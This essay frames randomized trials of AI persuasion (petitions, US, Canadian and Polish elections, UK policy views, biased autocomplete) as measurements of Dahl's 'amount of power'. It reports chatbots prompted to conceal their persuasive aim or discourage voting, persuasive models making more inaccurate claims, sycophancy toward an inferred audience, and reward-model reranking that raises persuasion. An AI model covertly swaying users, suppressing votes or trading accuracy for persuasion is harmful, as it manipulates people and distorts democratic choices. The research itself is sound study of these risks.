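# What randomized trials show about the power of AI systems over human decisions

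## What does it mean to measure power with a randomized experiment?

AI systems now advise people, argue with them and choose much of what they see on a screen. To measure how much these systems change what people do, researchers run randomized trials, like those used to test drugs. They randomly assign some people to interact with the AI system and others to get something else or nothing, then compare how the two groups behave. Researchers use the second group, called the control arm, to estimate what everyone would have done without the system.

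*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of this kind. Adults in the UK chatted for a few minutes with an AI model that was instructed to persuade them to sign a real petition, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the suffering of pigs. The control arm chatted with an AI model about something neutral, such as recycling. In the first study, with 8,000 people, those in the persuasion arm were 12.8 percentage points (pp) more likely to sign. (An increase from 50% to 60% is 10 pp.) In the second, with 9,950 people and a new set of persuasion strategies, the difference was 19.7 pp.

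Getting people to do what they would not otherwise have done is close to what political scientists mean by power. One of their best-known definitions has the same arithmetical form as the 12.8. Understanding this resemblance and its limits requires that definition and an idea from statistics about what it means for one thing to affect another.

### Dahl's amount of power

Robert Dahl's intuitive idea of power, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), was that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He illustrated this with two examples. In the first, a man on a street corner commands every driver to keep to the right, and they all do. Most people would think him mentally ill if he believed this showed his power over them, because the drivers were going to keep right anyway. In the second, a policeman orders traffic to turn at an intersection where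 it ordinarily goes straight, and it turns. The policeman, acting in that role, does have power over the drivers, because they would have gone straight without him.

The bare statement that A has power over B struck Dahl as neither interesting nor informative. He wanted four things spelled out. The base is the stock of resources that A can draw on: for a US president dealing with a senator, these include patronage, the veto and even charm. A base does nothing until somebody uses it, and the means are the acts by which A does so, such as promising a judgeship or threatening a veto. The scope consists of the responses of B that A can affect, for instance passing a bill or letting a veto stand. The amount, finally, is a difference between two probabilities, which Dahl labeled M, from *Macht*, the German word for power:

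$$M = P(x \mid A \text{ acts}) - P(x \mid A \text{ does not act})$$

Here x is B's response and the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the Senate votes for a tax increase with probability 0.4 if the President appeals for one on national television, and with probability 0.1 if he does not. Then M is 0.3. This figure applies only to that appeal and that vote, not to presidential power in general, and another act or bill would have its own M. Dahl also saw no satisfying way to combine scope, number of respondents and change in probability into a single scale.

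Dahl's other example came from his teaching. The chance that a student called Jones will read *The Great Transformation* over the holidays is 1 in 100. If Dahl asks him to read it, the chance is still 1 in 100, so asking gives Dahl no power over Jones's holiday reading. If Dahl threatens to fail him in the course, the chance rises to 99 in 100, and M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The two cases differ only in the means Dahl uses and the base behind it.

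M is 1 when A always gets B to do what B would never otherwise do, and 0 when A's act makes no difference. It can also be negative. If a son would otherwise stay home and mow the lawn, but always goes swimming when his father asks him to mow it, M is −1. Calculating M does not require knowing the father's intentions, only deciding which response counts as positive. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, remarked that once someone in this position knows about the spite, he can still use it by ordering the opposite of what he wants.

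Riker compared Dahl's formula with four others, including one that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik developed for voting bodies. They define a voter's power as the share of all possible voting orders in which that voter casts the deciding vote. Those shares always add up to 1, so somebody always has power. Under Dahl's formula, everyone's power over everyone else can be zero, so an experiment that looks for power in his sense may find none.

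Dahl also set conditions for calling a relation power. A's act has to come before B's response, even if only slightly. He imagined a corporation whose president announces policies and immediately gets the top officials to comply. An investigator then finds that the head of the sales department had proposed every one of those policies to the president first. A and B also need some connection through which A's act can reach B. Dahl left "connection" undefined and valued this condition mostly because it lets researchers rule out cases where A has no opportunity to reach B.

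### The chameleon

Dahl's verbal definition of power depends on what B would otherwise have done. His formula, when computed from historical records, compares how often B responds when A acts with how often B responds when A does not. The definition and the formula agree only if the occasions when A acts are like those when A does not in every other way that matters. Dahl was aware of this, and in the Jones example he asked the reader to assume that nothing else relevant in Jones's environment had changed. But his formula does not include that assumption, and he deliberately avoided the question of whether power is a kind of causation.

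An invented history of the tax appeal shows what can go wrong. The Senate holds twenty sessions, ten during a fiscal crisis and ten in calm times. It raises taxes in half of the crisis sessions and in none of the calm ones. The President's appeals have no effect, but he tends to make them during crises.

| | Sessions with an appeal | Tax increases | Sessions without an appeal | Tax increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
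| Crisis | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Calm | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| All | 10 | 4 | 10 | 1 |

Taxes rise in 4 of the 10 sessions with an appeal and in 1 of the 10 without. M calculated from the records is therefore 0.3, as in Dahl's example, even though the appeals changed nothing. The crises caused both the President's appeals and the Senate's votes.

Dahl had met this difficulty in his own research when he, James March and D. Nasatir tried to rank 34 US senators by their influence over the Senate's decisions on foreign policy and on taxes and the economy between 1946 and 1954. They needed to know whether each senator had worked for a measure, worked against it or done nothing before each vote, but nobody keeps such a record. So they used a senator's recorded vote as a proxy for his earlier efforts. Because a roll call never shows a senator doing nothing, they compared the Senate's decisions when he was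 for a measure with its decisions when he was against, taking two senators at a time. Senator George normally outranked Senator Knowland if the Senate was more likely to pass a bill that George favored and Knowland opposed than one that Knowland favored and George opposed.

The results looked sensible. Dahl then described a senator for whom the method would fail. This chameleon takes no position in advance, guesses how the majority will vote, and votes that way. If he guesses perfectly and the Senate passes 60 bills out of 100, it passes every bill he votes for and none of the 40 he votes against. The difference between the two proportions is 1, the largest possible, even though he has not changed any colleague's vote. Dahl observed that if anyone has power in this case, the Senate has power over the senator.

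Dahl also described the case of a "satellite", who follows one powerful colleague and so ranks as high as that colleague. His example was Senator Hoey, who was in the top group with George on both subjects. Dahl had no evidence that Hoey followed George, and the roll calls couldn't settle the question because they would look the same either way.

Closer attention to timing would not be enough, because a chameleon who announced his guess a week early would satisfy the time-lag condition and still only be forecasting the vote. Dahl's own remedy was to count chameleon behavior as doing nothing. That works in principle, but applying it requires observing what senators do before the roll call, and Dahl thought there would probably never be many such observations.

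### What a coin toss adds

Statisticians later gave this problem a precise form. Building on Rubin's *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974), Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) assigns each person in a study two numbers, called potential outcomes. $Y_t$ is the response the person would give under the treatment, and $Y_c$ is the response the same person would give under the control condition. For a yes-or-no response, each is 1 or 0. The effect of the treatment on that person is $Y_t - Y_c$, so the effect is 1 for someone who would sign a petition after talking with an AI model but not otherwise.

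Nobody can observe both numbers for the same person. Once Dahl has threatened Jones, we can't observe what Jones would have read without the threat. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The statistical solution is to estimate an average effect instead of an individual one. The average treatment effect is the mean of $Y_t - Y_c$ over a whole population. It equals the mean of $Y_t$ minus the mean of $Y_c$, and a researcher can estimate those two means from different people.

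Records alone still do not supply them. They contain $Y_t$ only for those who in fact got the treatment and $Y_c$ only for those who did not, and the two sets of people may differ from the start. Holland's name for the difference between the recorded averages was the prima facie causal effect. M is exactly this when someone calculates it from historical records of when A acted and how B responded. If the treatment has the same effect on everybody, he showed, then

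$$\text{prima facie effect} = \text{average effect} + \big[E(Y_c \mid \text{treated}) - E(Y_c \mid \text{untreated})\big]$$

where E stands for a mean. The bracket compares what the two groups would have done if neither had received the treatment. In the invented tax history the average effect is 0 and the bracket is 0.4 − 0.1, so the entire recorded M of 0.3 is error.

Random assignment removes the bracket, apart from chance differences between the groups, which tend to shrink as the groups grow. When a coin decides who gets the treatment, the decision is unrelated to anything about the person, including how that person would have responded. If a coin decides whether the President appeals, the crisis sessions divide about evenly between the two groups, taxes go up in roughly a quarter of the sessions with or without an appeal, and M comes out near zero, as it should. If a coin decides which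 side the chameleon works for before each vote, he can no longer act on the guesses that earned him his top rank, and the Senate passes about 60% of the bills whichever side he is assigned.

What remains is bookkeeping. The mean of a variable that is 1 for yes and 0 for no is the proportion of yeses, so the mean of $Y_t$ is the probability that a person drawn from the population responds if A acts, and the mean of $Y_c$ is the probability that such a person responds if A does not. Hence

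$$M = E(Y_t) - E(Y_c)$$

So for a yes-or-no response, M is the average treatment effect, with A's act as the treatment and A's not acting as the control. This is the M of a typical member of the population, and any particular person may differ from the average. Holland warned that if effects vary a lot, the average may be irrelevant to the individual someone cares about.

The idea of studying influence by experiment is as old as Dahl's definition. In 1956 March published a paper in *Sociometry* on measuring influence in experimental and semi-experimental groups. Dahl listed it among his references and acknowledged a particularly heavy debt to March. But the two defined influence differently. In the version of March's definition that Riker examined, influence is the ability to narrow the range of possible outcomes rather than to change what another person does.

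### Reading AI trials as measurements of power

AI systems suit this kind of measurement much better than senators do. A researcher can have the system perform the act for one person and not for the next, thousands of times. The control arm shows what happens when A does nothing, or at least does something unrelated, which the roll calls did not show.

Dahl's terms fit the petition trials fairly well. The means was a persuasive conversation, which averaged about five turns in the first study. The scope was signing a real petition with one's name and email address. M was 0.128 in the first study and 0.197 in the second. The base is harder to identify, but it presumably includes the model's store of facts, its fluency, and the attention of participants, whom the researchers were paying. The conversation came before the signing and provided the connection. Hackenburg and colleagues also adjusted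 for how far people supported the petition beforehand, which makes the estimate more precise but doesn't change the quantity it estimates. Randomization makes the groups alike only at the moment of assignment, so dropout remains a weakness. Of the people assigned, 4.0% in the first study and 2.9% in the second dropped out before the end, though the researchers saw no sign that dropout differed by AI model or persuasion strategy.

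Results from other trials have to be converted before they can be used to calculate M. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), with nearly 77,000 participants, measured political attitudes on a scale from 0 to 100, so its average treatment effects are in points on that scale, not differences in probability. Converting them would mean picking a cut-off, say support above 50, and counting the people on each side of it.

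Randomized trials also produce many figures that do not come from the randomization. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) studied 2,302 people in the UK who talked with GPT-4o, and randomized whether the model had personal information about the user. Of the users whose chatbot had this information, 77% later reported following its advice, compared with 73% of the others, so M for personalization is about 0.04. The study also found that people who followed the advice gained more in well-being than people who did not, but it did not randomize who followed the advice. The authors caution that people who were already motivated to change their lives may have been both more willing to follow advice and more likely to feel better, which is the same problem as in the fiscal crisis example. The gap in well-being therefore cannot count as an amount of power, although the 0.04 can.

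The researchers who run these trials do not present them as applications of Dahl, and neither of the two persuasion papers cites him. Reading their effect sizes as amounts of power is therefore an interpretation, and it goes beyond Dahl in two ways. He distinguished "power" from "cause", whereas a trial estimates only a causal effect. He also limited the relation to human beings, including the groups and offices they form. *Automatic Authorities* (2024), a philosophical treatment of power and AI, suggests that a system running on pre-programmed rules may be only a tool of the people who deployed it. It suggests that a system may exercise power itself if it has learned its own behavior and works at a speed and scale beyond those people's effective control.

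Theorists have come closer to Dahl than experimenters have. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) cites him and defines the power of an AI advisor as the furthest it could move events from the person's default, the course the person would take with no advisor. Oberman measures this distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a single yes-or-no response, that is the absolute value of M. But Oberman takes the maximum over everything the advisor might say. Performative power, a measure devised for online platforms, takes a maximum in a similar way. A trial measures M only for the one act the researchers chose to test.

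Dahl expected this kind of mismatch between a concept and its measures. His paper ends with a dialogue in which an "operationalist" proposes dropping the concept of power, since each researcher adapts it to the available data and no two versions are strictly comparable. The theorist grants nearly all of this. He answers that researchers may well have to use defective measures, but that if they can compare them with a formal concept, they will at least know how the measures are defective.

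## Whose power does a trial measure, and compared with what?

To apply Dahl's formula to a trial, a researcher must decide what counts as A acting and what counts as A not acting. An AI system can argue for an option, argue against it, chat about something else or stay switched off. Comparing any two of these conditions gives an effect size, and different pairs give different effect sizes. The choice of conditions also determines whose power the trial measures, because a trial can only show the effect of whatever differed between its arms.

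### Working for, working against and doing nothing

Dahl assumed that a senator does one of three things before a vote, and he gave a separate probability of the Senate passing the measure in each case.

| | Senator works for it | Senator works against it | Senator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that it passes | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ |

This gives two amounts of power, one for each direction in which the senator can work:

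$$M_1 = p_1 - p_3 \qquad M_2 = p_3 - p_2$$

The order changes in $M_2$ because a senator who works against a measure succeeds when its chances fall. Dahl then added the two:

$$M^* = M_1 + M_2 = p_1 - p_2$$

The probability for doing nothing cancels out, so Dahl could estimate $M^*$ from roll calls.

Suppose 58% of people choose an option when an AI system argues for it, 50% when the system is silent, and 45% when it argues against it. Then $M_1$ is 0.08, $M_2$ is 0.05 and $M^*$ is 0.13. All three are correct, but a report that "the AI moves people by 13 points" would mislead anyone who wanted to know the effect of the AI speaking up rather than staying silent.

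The 58% and the 45% alone don't determine $M_1$ and $M_2$. If 62% would have chosen the option with the AI silent, then arguing for it lowered that share, so $M_1$ is −0.04 and $M_2$ is 0.17, which still add up to 0.13. An $M^*$ of zero is ambiguous too. It can mean that the AI has no effect, like Dahl's senator who changes nothing whatever he does, or that two effects cancel. If 50% choose the option with the AI silent and 55% choose it whether the AI argues for or against it, $M_1$ is 0.05 and $M_2$ is −0.05, so $M^*$ is zero.

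### Chatbots for Harris and for Trump

The best-known trial of the $M^*$ kind is Lin, Czarnek and colleagues' *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). In late August and early September 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They also randomized whether the three-round conversation was about policy or the candidates' personal qualities, and participants picked the issue or quality that mattered most to them. The prompt gave the chatbot the participant's voting intentions and told it to raise support for its candidate, be respectful and rely on facts. It also told the chatbot to encourage its candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting.

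The researchers reported the results for voting intentions in their replies to the journal's referees. Participants who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.06 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who talked with the pro-Trump one. The pro-Trump chatbot raised the intention to vote for Trump by 2.22 points relative to the pro-Harris one. Each figure is an $M^*$ for a different response, and the two differ because people could also choose a third candidate or not vote. Switching the chatbot from Trump's side to Harris's therefore moved the margin between the candidates by about 5.3 points.

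Everyone in the trial talked with one advocate or the other, so the trial has no $p_3$. Lin and colleagues did compare answers before and after the conversation. Intentions to vote for Harris rose by 2.13 points among people who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, and intentions to vote for Trump rose by 1.41 points among those who talked with the pro-Trump one. These changes resemble $M_1$, with the participant's earlier answer in place of silence. But without a control arm, they also include the effect of anything else that happened between the two questions, such as spending several minutes thinking about the election.

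The researchers surveyed 1,936 of the participants again, 41 days later on average, and about 34% of the initial effect remained. All of these results are based on survey answers. The researchers told participants about the experiment before election day to avoid influencing real votes.

The researchers then ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada, with chatbots for Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, with chatbots for Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports samples of about 1,500 and 2,100. Among people who did not initially support the chatbot's candidate, vote choice changed by roughly 10 points. This figure is not directly comparable with the American 3.06 because it describes how a subgroup's answers changed. People who don't support a candidate at the start can only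 move toward that candidate, so some of the 10 points may be ordinary changes of mind that would also have appeared in a control group with no chatbot conversation.

The effects seem to have been larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans already knew a great deal about Trump, that a two-party race may leave less room for persuasion, and that the American chatbots may have sent a mixed message by trying both to win over opponents and to discourage them from voting. A smaller trial of 501 people produced the largest shifts of all, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics.

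The Canadian and Polish experiments also randomized parts of the prompt. Telling the chatbot not to use facts and evidence made it significantly less persuasive in both countries. Telling it not to tailor its arguments to the participant, which only the Polish experiment tested, made no significant difference. These tests compare ways of arguing for the same candidate, so they show which methods of persuasion matter but don't measure the chatbot's total power.

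### Choosing the control arm

To measure $M_1$, a researcher must choose among several conditions that could represent "does nothing". The table extends the invented case, in which 58% choose the option after the AI argues for it.

| Control arm | Share choosing the option | M | What M describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 50% | 0.08 | The effect of adding the AI conversation to people's lives |
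| Neutral chat with the AI | 51% | 0.07 | The effect of its arguing, beyond that of chatting |
| Static text making the same case | 56% | 0.02 | The effect of conversation, beyond that of reading |
| Human persuader | 57% | 0.01 | The effect of replacing a person with the AI |

Comparing a chatbot with no contact gives the broadest measure of its power, because the result includes every effect of the conversation, even the time spent and the reminder that a decision is coming. This is the right comparison for asking what happens when a campaign sends a chatbot to people it would otherwise have left alone. The petition trials by Hackenburg and colleagues used a neutral chat as the comparison instead, which separates persuasion from those side effects. Their figures therefore leave out any influence that comes simply from talking with an AI.

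A trial can understate an AI system's power if it compares the system with persuasive static text. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran three experiments with 4,829 people in total and found that reading persuasive AI-written messages changed attitudes on policies such as a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailoring a message to its reader nor making the exchange interactive was clearly more persuasive than a generic AI-written message. A near-zero difference between a chatbot and a static message is therefore compatible with both being considerably more persuasive than no message.

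The human comparison works the same way. If $p_{AI}$ and $p_H$ are the shares who choose the option after hearing from the AI and from a person, then

$$(p_{AI} - p_3) - (p_H - p_3) = p_{AI} - p_H$$

so the trial measures how much more power the AI has than the person, and silence cancels out again. Lin and colleagues cite *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* as evidence that AI can do better than humans. A result like that matters to an organization deciding whether to replace its canvassers. It doesn't give the AI's power over the voter, which could be large even if the AI lost to the human.

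Dahl's idea of power depends on what B would otherwise do, which suggests a way to choose a baseline. Someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate would probably have searched the web or asked a friend if the chatbot had not existed. For that person, a web search would be a better baseline than no answer. Choosing a baseline is harder for a platform that ranks content, because it has to put something first.

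### Who controls the prompt

In the American election trial, the researchers told one chatbot to support Harris and the other to support Trump. The 3.06 points therefore measure the power available to someone who can choose which side the chatbot argues for, and cannot be the effect of a preference the AI already had. In Dahl's terms, the person who chooses is A, the conversation is the means, and the AI model is part of the base.

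Using this power does not seem to require much skill. In Poland, Lin and colleagues replaced their carefully written instructions with a bare request to persuade the participant, and found no significant difference. The estimated effect was 1.82 points lower with the bare request (95% confidence interval from 6.31 lower to 2.68 higher), so a moderate advantage for the careful prompt remains possible. Persuasiveness also did not differ significantly between the three AI models they tried in Canada or the two in Poland. Both results fit the view that the instruction to persuade matters more than its wording or the choice among these models.

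The developer still has some power over what the model does, since it trains the model and can decide which instructions the model will refuse. The cognitive scientist Stephan Lewandowsky, in comments to Scientific American, asked how people could detect models that someone had designed with an antidemocratic ideology, and separately how to stop others from using prompts to turn existing models into antidemocratic persuaders. Measuring the developer's power would require a trial that randomized how the developer built the model.

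Sometimes the prompt writer tells a model to persuade people but leaves the details of the position to the model. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports a trial in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. All of them held a view at odds with the consensus among academic economists. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for that consensus but, according to the published version of the study, let the model determine what the consensus was.

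The trial, though, randomized what people heard about ChatGPT beforehand. Some read that its training data favored the opposing party, and one version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. The warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive, so its apparent impartiality was part of the base of its power, much as Dahl counted a president's charm as part of his. This also makes the election trial harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues write that they told participants the AI was neutral and non-judgmental, whereas Nature Asia (2025) describes the participants as aware that it would try to persuade them. If people's beliefs about a chatbot change its effect, the same prompt could have a different M when the chatbot carries a campaign's name.

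### Opinions nobody asked for

People who use AI to write or look something up have usually not asked it to change their minds. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) tested whether a writing assistant can change them anyway. The 1,506 participants wrote a reply to a social media post about whether social media is good for society. One group's assistant suggested text in favor of social media, another's suggested text against it, and a control group wrote without an assistant. The three groups match Dahl's three columns, so a trial like this can estimate $M_1$ and $M_2$ separately.

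Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In two experiments with 2,582 people, those who wrote with a biased autocomplete shifted toward the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The information scientist Mor Naaman told the magazine that few people realize this kind of influence is happening.

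The assistants did not ask anyone to agree with them, but the researchers had chosen the assistants' opinions. These trials therefore measure the power of whoever configures a writing tool, which in practice is a developer or a company that builds on the developer's model. To measure the power of a model's own leaning, a trial would have to use an assistant for which nobody had chosen which opinion it would favor.

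*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) came closer to that. The trial took place before Joe Biden left the 2024 presidential race and had 935 participants, all US registered voters. Of these, 695 discussed Biden's and Trump's policies over five exchanges with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, all now several generations old. The prompts did not tell the models to persuade anyone. The other 240 participants wrote down their own thoughts on the candidates. Participants divided 100 points between Biden and Trump before and after the task. Compared with the writers, those who talked with a model moved toward Biden by 1.5 points for Llama 3, 1.7 for Claude 3 and 2.3 for GPT-4.

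The paper's more striking figure, a rise in Biden's lead from 0.7% to 4.6%, comes from comparing the same people before and after, without using the control group. Potter and colleagues describe the control group as additional data and defend the comparison with it by showing that the two groups had similar demographics and starting preferences. That is weaker support than a single random assignment of everyone would give.

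It is also unclear whether the models' leaning caused the shift. All three favored Biden in the conversations, Llama 3 the most and GPT-4 the least, yet GPT-4 had the largest effect and Llama 3 the smallest. Among initially neutral voters, however, stronger pro-Biden responses went along with larger moves toward Biden. Potter and colleagues say they cannot tell which aspect of the conversations moved people. A better control arm would be the same model with its leaning removed. Potter and colleagues reduced the leaning in two versions of Llama 3.1 by altering the models' internal representations, but they did not do this in the trial with voters.

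A more recent paper, *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), separates the slant that AI-written history has by default from the slant that a prompt adds. One of its two topics was the Seattle General Strike of 1919. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell says that AI answers influenced opinions even when the answers were accurate and nobody had prompted the AI to persuade. He calls the effects modest but thinks they could build up in people who often use chatbots for facts.

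Unrequested slants can affect purchases too. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries were more positive. If half the readers of the original would buy, M would be 0.16 if the 32% is a relative increase, or 0.32 if it is a difference in percentage points. In both cases, M compares the summary with a human-written review rather than with no review.

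Even a model's default political leaning may partly be a guess about its audience, as with Dahl's chameleon. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) asked models which answer a person posing a political question would prefer. With no information about the person, the models named the Democratic-leaning answer 75% of the time on average and the Republican-leaning one 11% of the time. The paper cautions that a model's account of its expectations may not match the process that produces its answers. In Potter and colleagues' conversations, the models were more favorable to Biden when talking with his supporters but still favored him when talking with Trump's, which suggests that models both adapt to their audience and have a leaning of their own.

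The leaning also depends partly on how the developer trains the model. Potter and colleagues ran simulated votes on some models before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The base version of Mixtral chose Biden in 47 of 100 runs, and the trained version chose him in all 100. Llama 3 went from 85 to 100, while Qwen was already at 100 before the training. The researchers could not identify which part of the training was responsible, and their results do not show that any developer intended the shift.

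### Can an AI be A?

If nobody chose the direction of an influence, the AI itself is a natural candidate for A. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the election trial by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, has a figure titled "AI models as political actors". Dahl used "actor" more narrowly, for humans and groups of humans, from individuals to nation-states and "other human aggregates".

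Dahl acknowledged that ordinary speech extends power to animals and objects, but he restricted his study to human beings, partly because they would keep researchers busy enough. M can be calculated even if A is not human and intends nothing. Dahl mentioned the common remark that Stalin had negative power over the US Congress's spending on foreign aid, though Stalin was not trying to increase it. On this view, a chatbot that influences voters can have power over them even if no one intended the effect. *Automatic Authorities* likewise allows that some systems may exercise power themselves.

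However, M is too permissive to settle who has the power. If a traffic light replaced Dahl's policeman and drivers obeyed just as before, M would be unchanged, but most people would still say that the city has the power and uses the light to exercise it. Dahl's idea of a base is another reason to question whether the power is the chatbot's, since A has to use a base, and it is doubtful whether a chatbot uses its fluency or is simply fluent. A chatbot instructed to support Harris is much like the traffic light. One with an unplanned leaning is less like it, because nobody chose that leaning.

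That difference may not last once the developer learns about the leaning, because the developer can then keep the leaning or try to remove it. The difference in voters' behavior between those two choices is an M with the developer as A. Like the father with the contrary son, the developer can use an effect it did not intend.

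## How much do AI systems persuade people in trials?

Most of the evidence comes from two large sets of UK experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025) compares 19 AI models and several ways of making them more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares newer models with human persuaders, including four world champion debaters. Kobi Hackenburg led both projects and the petition trials. On average, a conversation with a persuasive AI raised people's agreement with a policy by about 9 points on a 100-point scale in the first project and about 13 in the second.

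### From points to probabilities

The *Science* experiments recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample of 76,977 contains 42,357 different people, since many took part in more than one experiment. Each participant rated a policy, such as reaching net zero carbon emissions in the UK by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The rating combined three answers on scales from 0 to 100: how much they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea (scored in reverse) and whether it would have good consequences. An AI model then argued for the policy, under instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Participants had to stay for two exchanges and could continue for up to ten. They averaged seven exchanges over nine minutes, then rated the policy again.

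The experiments compare people who had a persuasive conversation with a control group who didn't, so they estimate Dahl's $M_1$, the effect of arguing for something rather than doing nothing. In his terms, the actor is whoever picks the policy and writes the prompt, and the means is a persuasive chat. The respondents are UK adults on a survey site, and the scope is the rating they give a few minutes later. The amount is 9.4 points, averaged over the conditions tested.

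Both papers call these points "percentage points", although turning them into differences in probability requires a cut-off. Let $M(k)$ be the change that the conversation makes in the chance of a rating above the cut-off $k$. The mean of a 0–100 rating equals the area under the curve that gives, for each $k$, the share of people above $k$. It follows that

$$E(Y_t) - E(Y_c) = \int_0^{100} M(k)\,dk$$

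An effect of 9.4 points therefore means that $M(k)$ averages 0.094 over all possible cut-offs. $M(k)$ could be much larger or smaller at the cut-off that matters for a decision.

Suppose a conversation adds 10 points to everyone's rating of a policy, and people vote for the policy if they rate it above 50. If everyone starts at 45, everyone switches to voting for it and M is 1. If half start at 20 and half at 80, no votes change and M is 0. If the ratings start out spread evenly between 0 and 90, the share above 50 rises from 44% to 56%, and M is 0.11. The number of points is a good guide to the number of votes only in the last case. Even then, the trial would have to measure votes separately, because a vote is a different response from a rating.

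### What made the models more persuasive

The experiments randomized several features at once, which lets the researchers compare them on the same scale.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) | Effect before the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
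| Choosing the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Conversation instead of a static message, GPT-4o | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Conversation instead of a static message, GPT-4.5 | 3.6 | 6.9 |

The first row is a prediction from a line fitted across models of different sizes. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, moved people by 1.2 points, and the researchers could not rule out zero effect. Larger models were consistently more persuasive among the open models, which the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way, but size was a poor predictor among commercial models. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, although both were probably larger.

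The same version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024 that was thought to be the same size. The difference presumably came from post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text. This difference was larger than the 3.2 points the fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The researchers tried two kinds of post-training themselves. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations made no significant difference. The other method increased persuasion by using a reward model, a separate AI model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one the reward model ranked highest. This raised the effect of a small version of Llama from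 about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the August 2024 GPT-4o.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* concludes from this that even people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. That may be right, but the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, so part of the small model's persuasiveness came from a much larger model. Someone who wanted to avoid commercial models would need a different reward model.

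No form of personalization added more than a point to the models' persuasive effect, a surprise for anyone worried about microtargeting. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in later experiments also age, party, education and other details. Lin and colleagues' Polish experiment had also suggested that personalization adds little.

Of the eight prompts tested, the one that worked best was an instruction to give people new facts and evidence. Two strategies from research on human persuasion, moral reframing (connecting a policy to the listener's values) and deep canvassing (starting with a long period of listening), did worse than a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. This may only mean that AI models are bad at these strategies, or that people do not much value being listened to by a machine.

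Unlike the study by Argyle and colleagues, these much larger experiments found a clear advantage for interactive messages over static ones, but it seems to have been short-lived. After a month, the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and that of a 200-word static message from 6.1 to 3.0. The one-month estimates are imprecise, but they give little reason to think that talking to the AI had a more lasting effect than reading a message from it. In a second set of GPT-4o conversations, the effect fell from 9.0 points to 3.8.

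To see how far all the features together could push people, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict which combinations would persuade most. They then looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, using a model not trained on those conversations. The effect averaged 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed with the policy. This comes closer than the result of a single trial arm to the maximum that Oberman uses to define an advisor's power, but it covers only the combinations the researchers tested.

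### More claims, less accuracy

The features that made models more persuasive mostly led them to make more factual claims. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. Across prompts, each additional claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across conditions, and for 75% among commercial models.

The claims also became less accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than inaccurate, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two professional fact-checkers. The prompt to use facts and evidence lowered the March 2025 GPT-4o's share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. Overall, that version's share was 13 percentage points lower than that of the less persuasive August 2024 version. In the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasion,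 the models made an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations.

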